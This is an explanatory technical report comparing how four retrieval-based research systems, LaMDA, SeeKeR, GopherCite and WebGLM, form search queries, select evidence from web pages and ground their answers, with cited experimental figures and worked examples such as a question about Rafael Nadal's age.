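# Fixed-pipeline web search systems: how LaMDA, SeeKeR, GopherCite and WebGLM ground their answers

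## What a fixed search pipeline is, and the four systems in outline

A fixed-pipeline web search system connects a language model to a search engine through steps its designers set in advance. It forms a query, fetches text, selects the useful part and writes an answer, following the same routine for every question. This report covers four such research systems: Google's LaMDA (January 2022), Facebook AI Research's SeeKeR and DeepMind's GopherCite (both March 2022), and WebGLM (June 2023), from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu.AI. Their developers wanted to fix two faults of language models, which produce fluent but false statements and lack information about events after their training.

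### Why a language model on its own gets facts wrong

A language model is a program that predicts text. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of writing. LaMDA's pretraining text contained 1.56 trillion words. The parameters then hold whatever information about the world the model has retained, mixed with what it has learned about grammar and tone. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a large model that, given the opening sentences of a news story, continues in confident, brisk newspaper prose that has no connection to any trustworthy report. A model can write such prose because it can learn the patterns of prose from examples, but many facts follow no pattern.

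Birthdays are a good case. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation starts from a simpler task, which is to look at a statement and say whether it is valid or an error. Any language model can do duty as a judge here, if one counts as valid every statement to which the model gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues imagine testing this judge on a mixture, half valid statements and half random errors, and prove that

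err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of statements that the judge gets wrong. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of erroneous ones. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. For birthdays the ratio is also small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones is bound to produce false ones, even if its training text contained no mistakes. A related result is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

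Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests reward guessing instead, because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Developers tune their models to do well on such tests. The confident falsehoods that result are usually called hallucinations.

A model's knowledge also goes out of date, because its parameters stop changing when training ends. Thoppilan and colleagues give the example of the question "How old is Rafael Nadal?", whose answer changes every June. A larger model can memorise more rare facts, but it still can't memorise events that happened after its developers collected the training text.

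All four systems use the same remedy, retrieval. When a question comes in, the system looks up text outside the model and places it in the model's input beside the question, so that the model can read the answer instead of recalling it. The text can be newer than the model, and a user who sees it can check the answer against it. Tying what a model says to an outside source is called grounding. Thoppilan and colleagues note that a known source does not guarantee accuracy, but it lets people judge a reply by how reliable the source is and how faithfully the reply reproduces it. Retrieval also does not remove the pressure to guess. Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis covers models with search too, and a model whose search finds nothing useful is in the same position as a model without search.

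Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a much smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour. For example, Google's crowdworkers looked up the claims in LaMDA's replies and rewrote the replies to fit what they found, and the model learned from these examples to do the same. All four systems depend on fine-tuning because pretraining gives a model no practice in writing search queries or citing pages.

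Human preference data are records of which of two answers people preferred. DeepMind paid raters to make such comparisons for GopherCite, while WebGLM's developers took them from thumbs-up counts on question-and-answer forums. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that scores the quality of any answer. The system can then generate several candidate answers and return the highest-scoring one, which is called reranking. LaMDA also reranks, though it learned from ratings of single replies. SeeKeR has no scoring model of this kind.

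### The forerunners

None of the four started from nothing. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the field its standard recipe and its usual abbreviation, RAG. They cut the December 2018 edition of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A dense retriever, a model that turns questions and passages into vectors and ranks passages by how well the vectors match, picks the top five or ten passages for a question. A generator of 400 million parameters then reads each passage together with the question. In one version of the method, the probability of an answer y to a question x is a weighted sum over the retrieved passages z:

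p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x, z)

The first factor is the retriever's weight for a passage, and the second is the generator's probability of producing that answer given the passage. Lewis and colleagues trained the generator and the retriever's question encoder together, without labels for which passage was correct.

In their most telling experiment, they swapped the edition of Wikipedia that the system searched. They listed 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one, once with the old edition and once with the new. With the edition that matched the date, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. With the wrong edition, those figures fell to 12% and 4%. The model had not been retrained in between, so the answers to questions like these clearly came from the text. A system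 that answers this way will be as out of date as its pages. On one set of test questions, though, the system still correctly answered 11.8% of the questions whose answer appeared in no retrieved passage. Those answers must have drawn on the model's parameters, so a reader could not have confirmed them by checking the passages.

*Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (Komeili, Shuster and Weston, 2021) lists three drawbacks of building one's own document store, such as a copy of Wikipedia: it is hard to update in real time, it may hold only a limited number of documents, and it doesn't use the ranking that search engines have refined over decades. In the paper's system, one model reads the conversation and writes a search query, a commercial search engine (Bing) runs the query, and a second model reads the results along with the conversation and writes the reply. To train the system, the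 researchers paired crowdworkers for 9,633 conversations in which only one partner could search the web. That partner used the search engine in about 85% of turns. In the numerical experiments, Bing supplied only the page addresses, and the text came from a stored copy of the web. All three researchers later worked on SeeKeR, which adds a step between the search and the reply.

### What makes a pipeline fixed

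In a fixed pipeline, the designers set the steps and their order in advance. The model may do a great deal within a step, such as wording the query or selecting the sentence that matters from five long documents. But it cannot decide that a question needs no search, or search again because the first results were poor. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) writes this as a = f_pipeline(π_θ), where π_θ is the model's own way of choosing what to output, f_pipeline is the outside program that calls the model and handles what it returns, and a is what the whole system finally does. *MM-DeepResearch* (2026) uses the term "workflow-based search agents" for much the same design, and the survey *Large Language Models for Information Retrieval* (2023) classes all four systems as static agents.

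The alternative is a model that decides its own next step. After reading a result, it can reword the query, open another page, or stop if it has enough information. Sang and colleagues write this as π_agent ≡ π_θ, meaning that no outside program directs the model and the system's behaviour is the model's behaviour. OpenAI's WebGPT, which learned to operate a text browser, was an early step towards this design and is slightly older than all four systems here. By 2026 the approach was common. *A Survey of Large Language Model-Based Search Agents* (Xi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that search over many turns and plan as they go, and *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) studies the search records of more than 600 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The line between the two designs is not perfectly sharp. Sang and colleagues also count as pipelines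 systems in which a written prompt puts the model through a loop of thinking and acting, even though the model picks each action. This report uses a narrower definition that excludes them.

LaMDA is a borderline case because the model partly controls its own search. After reading a search result, it can send another query before it replies, up to a cap. The designers fixed the other steps. The model first writes candidate replies without looking anything up, and the system filters them for safety. Research follows, and then a ranking by quality. These fixed steps are enough to group LaMDA with the other three systems, but its control over further queries matters when the number of searches is at issue.

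### One question through the four systems

Thoppilan and colleagues published an example of how LaMDA handles a question about Nadal's age. For the other three systems, the account below illustrates how their published steps would apply to the same question. It is not based on logs of actual runs.

When asked how old Rafael Nadal is, LaMDA first drafts a reply from memory, "He is 31 years old right now", which was correct in late 2017. It then writes a query, "Rafael Nadal's age", and gets back a database entry with the figure 35. It changes the number in its draft to 35, and the user sees only the corrected version.

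*Language Models that Seek for Knowledge* (Shuster, Komeili and colleagues, 2022) introduced SeeKeR, which uses one model for three steps in a row, without writing a draft first. The model turns the conversation into a short search query, then copies out the most relevant words from the top five pages. These words are called the knowledge sentence, and here they give Nadal's age. The model then writes a reply from the conversation and the knowledge sentence.

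GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), sends the user's question to Google word for word. The model then writes many candidate answers, each based on a single page and accompanied by the page's title and a verbatim quote. A reward model scores the candidates, and the user receives the best one. If its score is below a set threshold, the system can abstain by returning "I don't know" instead.

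WebGLM (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2023) also passes the question to Google unchanged. It downloads the pages, splits them into paragraphs and uses a dense retriever to keep the five that match best. The model then writes several candidate answers with numbered citations to those paragraphs, and a scorer picks one.

Nadal's age is an easy question for LaMDA because its search tool has a ready-made entry for it. The other three systems have to find the answer on web pages. A page may give only his date of birth, so the model must calculate his age, or it may give an age that has since gone out of date. Small differences in what a system fetches can determine whether it gets such a question right.

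The table compares the four systems. A snippet is the short extract that a search engine returns with each result. B and M stand for billions and millions of parameters.

| | LaMDA | SeeKeR | GopherCite | WebGLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Google | Facebook AI Research | DeepMind | Tsinghua University and Zhipu.AI |
| Date | January 2022 | March 2022 | March 2022 | June 2023 |
| Model size | 137B (largest version) | 2.7B for dialogue; 345M to 1.5B for text completion | 280B | 10B |
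| Origin of the query | Written by the model from the conversation and its own draft | Written by the model from the conversation or the text to be completed | The user's question, unchanged | The user's question, unchanged |
| Text retrieved | Snippets and database entries | Five web documents | Long stretches of web pages | Five paragraphs from web pages |
| Evidence shown to the user | Web address of the source | None | Page title and verbatim quote | Numbered references to the paragraphs |
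| Method of choosing the answer | Safety filter, then ranking by predicted quality | No choice among finished replies | Reward model; abstention possible | Scorer trained on forum votes |
| Public availability | Not released | Code and models | Not released | Code, demo and data |

GopherCite's model is 28 times as large as WebGLM's and about 15 months older, so if one of them gives better answers, the pipeline may not be the reason. As the last row shows, outsiders can run SeeKeR and WebGLM themselves, but for LaMDA and GopherCite they depend largely on what the developers chose to measure and publish.

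### True, supported, preferred

We can ask whether an answer is true, whether the source shown with it supports it, and whether people prefer it to another answer. These questions are easy to mix up, and doing so causes a lot of confusion about search systems.

Suppose that in January 2022, when Nadal was 35, a system answers "31" and quotes a 2017 article that gives his age as 31. The quote supports the answer, but the answer is false. If the system instead answers "35" and quotes a sentence about his record at the French Open, the answer is true but unsupported, so the user has to trust it or look it up. A reader might well prefer a warm, well-organised paragraph with the wrong age to the bare figure "35".

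The four papers measure different mixtures of these things. LaMDA's main measure is groundedness: among replies that make claims about the world, the share that known sources support. It does not cover whether LaMDA showed the user a source, because Thoppilan and colleagues count citations separately. GopherCite's measure, supported and plausible, depends on the quote shown with the answer. Raters judge whether the answer is a reasonable reply to the question and whether the quote is enough to convince them that the whole answer is true. SeeKeR shows no evidence, so its replies could not be rated for support in that sense. Shuster and colleagues instead had people chat with the system and mark each reply for factual errors and how engaging it was, among other things. Liu and colleagues come closest to measuring each thing separately. They score whether WebGLM's answer is factually sound and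 whether its citations are correct, and they also had people rank answers from several systems with the citation marks removed.

Even carefully defined measures of support and preference can overlap with judgements of truth. Menick and colleagues told raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false, so their measure of support partly reflects truth, to an extent that depends on what the raters know. People in the WebGLM contest were to rank answers by quality, with correctness and truthfulness among the criteria, so the results reflect more than taste. Preference can also have little to do with the facts. Menick and colleagues report that raters choosing between GopherCite's answers and human ones often went by how an answer was put together, and one rater said it was sometimes hard to choose between two answers that gave much the same information in different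 words.

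## Producing the search query

Search results depend on the query, so a poor query harms every later step. GopherCite and WebGLM use the user's question as the query, SeeKeR writes a query from the conversation, and LaMDA writes queries to check its own draft.

### Forwarding the question

WebGLM sends the question to Google's search API and gets back a list of URLs, usually fewer than ten. GopherCite does the same, except that DeepMind's researchers sometimes added a site restriction. For a large share of the questions from Natural Questions, a collection of queries people had typed into Google, they appended "site:wikipedia.org", which limits the results to Wikipedia. For questions from ELI5, a collection from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", they appended "-site:reddit.com", which removes Reddit from the results. This mainly keeps the test fair, because the search could otherwise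 return the thread the question came from, including its human answers.

Restricting the search to Wikipedia keeps out unreliable pages, but it may not improve the answers. Menick and colleagues tested one version of GopherCite both ways on 115 Natural Questions items. When the system returned the first answer it generated, raters found 58.3% of answers supported and plausible with Wikipedia alone and 50.4% with the whole web. When it generated 64 candidates and returned the best, the figures were 74.8% with Wikipedia and 80.0% with the web. Each figure has a margin of six to eight points either way, so the test doesn't settle which search is better.

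Sending the question to the search engine unchanged suits question sets such as Natural Questions. Its questions were originally Google queries, so a query-writing step would have had little to improve. Liu and colleagues observed that the pages WebGLM found usually contained the information needed for an answer, along with a lot of irrelevant text.

### SeeKeR: one query from the conversation

SeeKeR was built for dialogue, and a line taken out of a conversation often makes a bad query. Its model therefore reads the whole conversation and generates a few search words. Because the same model does all of SeeKeR's steps, the surrounding program has to signal which step comes next. To get a query, the program appends a special token that the model learned in training to follow with search words. When generating the query, the model always picks the most probable next token, so the same conversation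 always produces the same query.

The training examples came from Wizard of the Internet, a set of crowdworker conversations that Komeili and colleagues had collected a year earlier. Its training portion contains 8,614 dialogues and 42,306 human-written queries. Shuster and colleagues kept only the last query a worker entered before replying, which left 35,137 examples. Workers entered an average of 1.19 queries in turns where they searched, so most of these turns had only one. When a worker searched again, the first results may have influenced the second query. The model was not given those results, so it had to learn to produce such queries on its first attempt without them.

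SeeKeR also has a version that continues a piece of text instead of holding a conversation. No comparable set of human queries existed for unfinished documents, so the researchers used web page titles instead. They cut each page at a random point and trained the model to predict the title from the text before the cut. They first simplified the titles by removing anything in brackets or after a hyphen, so that "Rafael Nadal - Official Site" would become "Rafael Nadal". In a variation, the model had to predict the title of a different page that contained a sentence similar to the next one in the text. This is closer to real searching, because that page would help with the continuation. The researchers combined about 1.57 million title examples with the human queries from Wizard of the Internet.

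A title is a sensible substitute for a query because both name a subject in a few words. But titles seldom include a date and often leave out the specific detail a reader wants.

### LaMDA: queries that check a draft

LaMDA's model takes the conversation and its own draft reply as input, and the first word of its output determines where the rest goes. If the word is "TS", for toolset, the program sends the rest to a set of tools: a calculator, a translator and a search system. If it is "User", the rest goes to the person. In the Nadal example, the model is given its draft and outputs "TS, Rafael Nadal's age". The program adds the toolset's result to the model's input. The model then outputs "User, He is 35 years old right now", and the person sees the corrected sentence.

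The model could have started its output with "TS" again instead of "User". Thoppilan and colleagues give "TS, Rafael Nadal's favorite song" as a possible further query. The model's output, rather than a hand-written rule, triggers each search and determines how many there are. The designers set only a maximum, to prevent an endless loop. This maximum is adjustable and is four in the paper's longer example.

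In that example, a user asks about the sculptures of Rosalie Gascoigne, and LaMDA drafts a reply that lists her among the artists who inspired Miró. This is almost impossible, because Miró was active until the late 1960s and Gascoigne had her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. LaMDA sends the query "Miró and Gascoigne" and gets one snippet, then sends the same query again and gets the second-ranked snippet. Because LaMDA gets lower-ranked results by repeating a query, a cap of four can mean fewer than four different searches. Neither snippet supports the claim about Miró, and the final reply omits it.

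The user never mentioned Miró, so his name was in the query only because the draft contained it. The advantage of writing the draft first is that the search can target the doubtful claim directly. A query written from the conversation alone would probably have returned pages about Gascoigne's sculptures and nothing about Miró. However, a system that reads those pages before it writes is less likely to mention Miró.

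The model learned this skill from 40,000 turns of dialogue containing crowdworkers' queries and corrections, and from another 9,000 turns hand-labeled for whether it had carried out a query or a correction properly.

### Where queries fail

In one conversation, SeeKeR searched for "when was sorry created". "Sorry" is the name of a board game and several songs, and the query didn't specify which was meant. The search returned the wrong information, and SeeKeR repeated it in its reply. In a conversation about a venue called Elsewhere, the earlier system of Komeili and colleagues left the venue's name out of its query and then didn't mention the venue in its reply. A person following either conversation would have known to include the missing information.

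Queries can also fail to target the right time period. Shuster and colleagues took 100 topics from Wikipedia's list of current events for January 2022. For each, they had SeeKeR continue the text "In recent developments we have learned the following about" followed by the topic. Many of the search results were not about recent events. They then added "January 2022" to every query and repeated the test with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. Raters with internet access judged the completions.

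| Share of completions that | Query as generated | With "January 2022" added |
|---|---|---|
| mention something from the last two months (on-topic) | 15% | 19% |
| contain some false information (hallucination) | 58% | 51% |
| contain some true information | 43% | 43% |
| follow sensibly from the prompt | 77% | 71% |

The first two rows improved and the last got worse. With 100 topics, a change of four points is about four completions, so chance alone could explain these differences. The direction is plausible, since a dated query should favour recent pages and a model trained mainly to predict titles has had little practice in adding dates. More than four in five completions still missed the recent news. The researchers added the suffix themselves because they knew that every topic in the test was recent, and it would harm a search about the history of the Rio Carnival.

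### Forwarding the question or learning to query

Forwarding the user's question needs no training data and no extra run of the model. Writing a query needs both, but the extra run adds little time because a query is only a few words long. By comparison, WebGLM's retrieval takes 5.3 seconds on average, mostly spent downloading pages. In 2022 the larger expense was paying people to produce training examples. Further searches add waiting time, and Liu and colleagues chose a single search for WebGLM partly because WebGPT's repeated browsing was slow.

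Another benefit of a written query is that people can read it. A developer who finds "when was sorry created" in the records can see at once what went wrong, write a better query and train the model on it. The drawback, Shuster and colleagues note, is that search engines are designed for a few words of ordinary language, while a machine could pack much more of the conversation into a longer query or a vector. An experiment by Komeili and colleagues suggests how much this matters. They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the reply that a human gave. When a stored copy of the web was searched by vectors, perplexity was 18.8 with a vector made from the whole conversation and 19.0 with one made from a short generated query. It fell to 17.7 when a generated query was sent to Bing. The systems also differed a little in how they combined the pages, but the short query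 seems to have raised perplexity only slightly, and Bing's ranking more than made up for it.

The case for training a model to write search queries is strongest in conversation. A user asked LaMDA about the first person to climb Everest, and then "How old was Hillary then?" LaMDA correctly answered that he was 33. The second question alone does not indicate that "then" means 1953, and a search engine given only that question might well return pages about Hillary Clinton.

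Coelho, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search*. They tested TopiOCQA, a set of conversations that often change subject, with BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. When the query was the user's latest question unchanged, a correct passage appeared in the top ten for only 4.0% of questions. When a trained model of 4 billion parameters rewrote the query, the figure was 58.9%. On QReCC, an easier set, the figures were 11.1% and 76.2%. Google is a much better search engine than BM25, so forwarding the question unchanged would probably fail less badly there, but Google still wouldn't have the earlier turns of the conversation.

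The small model needed training to write useful queries. Without it, the model scored 5.7% on TopiOCQA, barely better than the raw question, and 8.6% on QReCC, worse than the raw question. An untrained model eight times as large reached 21.8% on TopiOCQA. Coelho and colleagues trained the small model in two stages, neither of which required human-written queries. It first imitated examples from the larger model. It then learned by reinforcement, trying out rewrites and receiving a higher reward the nearer a search placed the correct passage to the top.

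SeeKeR and LaMDA learned to imitate people's queries, but people may not be the best models. On two further test sets, the 2026 system, which searches several times, ranked correct passages higher than human rewrites did. This kind of training is also possible with a commercial search engine because, as *Rethinking On-policy Optimization for Query Augmentation* (2025) points out, the developer needs only the engine's results, not its inner workings. The training does require a set of questions for which someone has marked the right pages.

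The gains are much smaller for questions that are already self-contained. In *Generalized Reinforcement Learning for Retriever-Specific Query Rewriter with Unstructured Real-World Documents*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained rewriters on long questions of this kind about a company's internal documents. Rewriting improved ranking quality by 9% with keyword search and by 11% with a system that searches images of pages, but brought no improvement with search by meaning or with a mixture of meaning and keywords. A rewriter also has to match its search engine. On the page-image system, the original questions scored 73.84 out of 100, but a rewriter trained for a different search method lowered the score to 42.29. These results support the choice GopherCite's and WebGLM's developers made, as long as their users ask single, complete questions.

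Rewriting can also lose information. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) notes that a rewrite may keep the request but drop the evidence around it, such as whether the user accepted a suggestion or only acknowledged it. SeeKeR limits the damage because its model sees the full conversation again when it writes the reply, but a bad query can still give the model the wrong pages to work from.

Some questions need more than one search. To find out how old Nadal's coach was when Nadal first won the French Open, a system must identify the coach, then find the coach's date of birth and the date of the win. If no single page has all of these facts, a system that searches once cannot answer the question. Of the four systems, only LaMDA can use one result to word the next query, though its developers, Thoppilan and colleagues, write that their progress was limited to simple questions of fact.

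Repeated searching can help even when a question needs only one fact. Coelho and colleagues compared a model that rewrites the query once with one that can search up to five times, reading the results in between. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the correct passage always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. The score rose from 34.3 to 41.4 on TopiOCQA, but only from 56.3 to 57.2 on QReCC. The share of questions with a correct passage in the top ten hardly changed on either set, so the extra searches mostly moved good passages higher. When the researchers replaced the retrieved passages with unrelated ones, ranking quality fell by more than a third. The model evidently used what it read between searches, which isn't possible in a pipeline that fixes its query before seeing any results.

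The model did not learn to limit its searches. It used all five in 93% of cases on TopiOCQA, compared with 4% on QReCC, and each round added more text for it to process. Its reward depended only on the final position of the correct passage, so training gave it no incentive to stop early. LaMDA addresses the same risk with a cap.

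## Finding pages and cutting them down to evidence

A search engine returns a list of addresses, titles and snippets. The pages themselves can be longer than a language model can read at once, and most of their text is irrelevant to the question. LaMDA uses only what the search tool returns and doesn't open the pages. The other three systems use the text of the pages, so they have to shorten it.

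### LaMDA's toolset

LaMDA's toolset takes a string of text and returns a list of strings. It sends every query to a calculator, a translator and an information retrieval system, without first checking which one suits the query, and joins their outputs in that order. A tool that can't parse the query returns an empty list. For example, the calculator turns "135+7721" into "7856", the translator turns "hello in French" into "Bonjour", and the retrieval system returns "Rafael Nadal / Age / 35" for "How old is Rafael Nadal?"

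When there is no ready-made entry of this kind, the retrieval system returns snippets from the open web with their URLs. Menick and colleagues describe these snippets as one or two sentences long. The model receives each snippet as the search tool cut it. In the conversation about Rosalie Gascoigne, the first snippet breaks off after "She first exhibited her art ...". The missing words may well have given the date of her first exhibition, which would have disproved the claim about Miró. LaMDA can't open the page to read the rest.

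The crowdworkers who corrected LaMDA's replies for its training data used the same toolset through the same plain-text interface, so the model learned to correct replies using the same kind of short strings it receives when answering users.

### SeeKeR: five documents, read separately

SeeKeR normally sends its query to Bing, keeps only the results that also appear in Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), and passes the top five to the model. This filter excludes pages too new to be in the archive. For the test on news topics from January 2022, Shuster and colleagues used the search engine Mojeek instead.

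SeeKeR's dialogue model combines the five documents by a method called fusion-in-decoder. The encoder pairs each document with the conversation and turns each pair into vectors separately. The program then joins the five sets of vectors end to end, and the decoder uses all of them to write the knowledge sentence one token at a time.

Encoding the documents separately saves a lot of computation. An encoder compares every token in its input with every other token, so the work grows with the square of the length. Five documents of 500 tokens need 5 × 500², or 1.25 million, comparisons when encoded separately, but 2,500², or 6.25 million, when joined into one string. The SeeKeR models that continue a text have no encoder, so the program places the documents in front of that text.

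A model can have the right five documents and still use the wrong part of them. When SeeKeR continued a text about the author Terry Teachout, it credited him with *The New Jim Crow*, which is by Michelle Alexander. One of the retrieved pages mentioned books by each author.

Shuster and colleagues tried to separate the two sources of error using the Wizard of the Internet conversations, in which the person searching had marked the sentences they relied on. They gave SeeKeR its own search results, then the document the person had used, then the exact sentences. They measured word overlap between SeeKeR's replies and the marked sentences, on a scale from 0 to 100, to estimate how much of the person's evidence reached the reply. Overlap was 8.3 with search results, 12.7 with the person's document and 21.6 with the marked sentences. Finding the sentence within the document seems to have been at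 least as hard as finding the document. Part of the gap is harmless, though, because a good reply can draw on a different sentence from the one the person chose.

For the models that continue a text, search results made prediction worse. The largest SeeKeR model of this type had a perplexity of 11.3 with retrieved documents, while GPT-2, the model it was built from, had 9.7 without any. SeeKeR reached 8.5 with an ideal document, but the researchers had found that document by looking for the sentence most similar to the one the model had to predict, which no real search could do. They expected a poor score with search results because text built around one retrieved fact will often differ from the single continuation that counts as correct, which is one reason to rely on human raters instead of perplexity.

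### GopherCite: one long window at a time

GopherCite takes up to ten results from Google and strips each page to plain text. Many pages exceed the model's limit, which Menick and colleagues give as 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 English words) in one place and 2,048 in another. The system therefore uses Google's snippet as a guide to which part of a page to keep.

The program looks for the snippet in the page's text by approximate matching, because the wording may differ slightly. If the best match scores below 0.75 out of 1, it discards the page. A score this low can mean that the page has changed since Google indexed it, or that text extraction removed the part the snippet came from. If the page passes, the program cuts out a window of text containing the snippet. The window starts at the first sentence that begins within the 500 characters before the snippet, so most of it is text that comes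 after the snippet. It would miss an answer that appears well before the snippet.

The model then reads one window at a time. If there are ten pages and the system draws 64 candidate answers, it cycles through the pages, so four pages get seven candidates each and the other six get six. Because each candidate is based on a single page, it can't confuse two pages, but it also can't combine facts from them.

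During supervised fine-tuning, the model saw more varied inputs. A third of the examples contained only the document that the target answer quoted. The rest contained between one and five documents in random order, which shared 3,840 tokens. Each document's share was proportional to a random number between 0.5 and 1.5, so draws of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 would give three documents 768, 1,280 and 1,792 tokens. The input always included the passage quoted in the target answer. In use, some of the pages in the rotation won't contain an answer, and GopherCite depends on its reward model to reject candidate answers drawn from those pages.

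### WebGLM: five paragraphs

WebGLM downloads its pages in parallel because loading them one after another would take minutes. It then splits their plain text into paragraphs at the line breaks, and the dense retriever picks the five paragraphs that go to the model.

The retriever is based on Contriever, a small model trained without labeled examples to place related texts close together. Liu and colleagues found that it was not selective enough. They had Contriever choose five paragraphs for each of 200 questions and checked the results by hand. Only 68.6% of the paragraphs were relevant. They then gave GPT-3 the same questions and paragraphs, along with one worked example, and asked it to write answers with citations. GPT-3 cited only some of the paragraphs, and 90.2% of its choices were correct. It was clearly better than Contriever at avoiding useless paragraphs, though the comparison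 doesn't measure how many useful ones it left out.

Running GPT-3 on every paragraph of every page would be slow and expensive, so Liu and colleagues instead used its choices of paragraphs to train Contriever. They already had a large set of answers that GPT-3 had written from retrieved paragraphs, and they later used the same set to train WebGLM to cite. The citation numbers in these answers were sometimes wrong, but the text taken from the paragraphs was usually right. So they ignored the numbers and measured how many words each answer shared with each paragraph.

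The measure is Rouge-1 precision. On its usual definition, it is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the paragraph:

p = Σ min(count in answer, count in paragraph) / number of words in answer

The sum runs over the different words in the answer, and taking the smaller count means a repeated word counts no more times than it occurs in the paragraph. Suppose we are comparing three paragraphs with the eight-word answer "Nadal won his first French Open in 2005".

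| Paragraph | Shared words | Rouge-1 precision |
|---|---|---|
| Nadal claimed a maiden French Open title in 2005 | Nadal, French, Open, in, 2005 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| Nadal was born in Manacor | Nadal, in | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| Nadal won his first Australian Open in 2009 | Nadal, won, his, first, Open, in | 6/8 = 0.75 |

The measure separates the useful first paragraph from the useless second one. But it gives the highest score to the third, which is about the wrong tournament, because it counts matching words and ignores their meaning. This kind of error is less likely in WebGLM's training data, where GPT-3 was given the paragraphs when it wrote each answer and tended to reuse words from those it relied on. Rouge-1 also ignores word order, which helps when GPT-3 has rearranged a sentence. When Liu and colleagues tested ways of checking citations on hand-labeled samples, Rouge-1 did better than Rouge-L,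 a variant that counts only words appearing in the same order in both texts.

To train the retriever, they used one Contriever to turn the question q into a vector and another to turn the paragraph r into a vector. The retriever's score is the inner product of the two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Training minimises the average of the squared error:

(E_Q(q) · E_R(r) − p)²

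E_Q and E_R are the two Contrievers, and p is the Rouge-1 precision. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but with two-entry vectors (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.4), the inner product is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. If p is 0.625, the error is −0.125 and its square is about 0.016. Training adjusts both Contrievers to bring the inner product closer to 0.625. Once trained, the retriever uses only the question, not an answer, to predict how heavily GPT-3's answer would have drawn on a paragraph.

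### How much the tuned retriever helps

Liu and colleagues tested the retriever by having it choose, from pairs of paragraphs for the same question, the one that shared more words with GPT-3's answer. The tuned retriever chose correctly for 69.36% of pairs. TF-IDF, an older method that weights shared words by their rarity, scored 46.85%, BM25 scored 40.33% and the untuned Contriever scored 18.54%.

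The size of this improvement is hard to interpret. Guessing would give about 50%, so 18.54% ought to mean that Contriever ranked most pairs backwards. Yet the correlation between its ranking and the correct one was close to zero (−0.016, where −1 would be a perfect reversal). The two results are inconsistent unless the accuracy figure treats ties or near-ties in some special way. The test also favours the tuned version, which had been trained to predict the quantity being measured. And untuned Contriever had selected all the paragraphs, so the test used only ones that it had already scored highly and would have trouble telling apart.

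Ratings of finished answers are a better guide. Liu and colleagues changed only the source of the paragraphs given to the answer-writing model, without reranking. People rated the answers' correctness from 0 to 3 and their truthfulness as 0 or 1.

| Source of the text | Correctness (0 to 3) | Truthfulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 1.982 | 0.645 |
| Untuned Contriever | 2.732 | 0.930 |
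| WebGLM's tuned retriever | 2.757 | 0.970 |
| WebGPT's references | 2.884 | 0.980 |

Nearly all of the gain in correctness comes from having web text at all. The untuned Contriever raises the score by 0.750, and tuning adds 0.025. The rise in truthfulness from 0.930 to 0.970 may matter more. In a test the size of the main one, which had 272 questions, it would mean about 11 fewer untruthful answers.

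Raters found WebGPT's references more relevant than WebGLM's. On a scale from 0 to 3, they gave the references of the largest WebGPT model 2.512 and WebGLM's 1.980. That WebGPT model had 175 billion parameters and chose its quotations while browsing, whereas WebGLM's two Contrievers together have at most 300 million parameters. But WebGPT also ran nearly four searches per question on average, so its advantage may come from finding better pages as well as choosing better passages.

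### Short selected text or long raw text

By Liu and colleagues' count, WebGPT collected three or four quotations per question, totaling about 435 tokens. GopherCite may read nine times as much from a single page. Menick and colleagues describe this as a deliberate choice to concentrate on reading comprehension. It leaves most of the selection to GopherCite's very large answering model, whereas WebGLM's much smaller model receives text that has already been filtered. Filtering first risks discarding the answer, which the answering model then cannot recover.

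Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) measured this risk in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*. They took 2,391 questions from Natural Questions and retrieved five Wikipedia pages for each, at least one of which contained the answer. They then shortened or reworded the pages in 13 ways and gave the altered pages to four open models. For each method, they also checked how often the answer remained in the page that had contained it. Some of the results for one model, Qwen 3.5 9B, are below.

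| Text given to the model | Length compared with the full pages | Answer survived | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 40.0% |
| Five full pages | 100% | 98.6% | 81.3% |
| The most relevant sentences, about half of each page | 51.3% | 96.9% | 79.9% |
| Snippets chosen by BM25 | 3.6% | 52.8% | 60.7% |
| Snippets chosen by a neural ranking model | 3.5% | 74.3% | 68.3% |
| Summaries written for the question by a 70-billion-parameter model | 1.7% | 95.2% | 80.8% |

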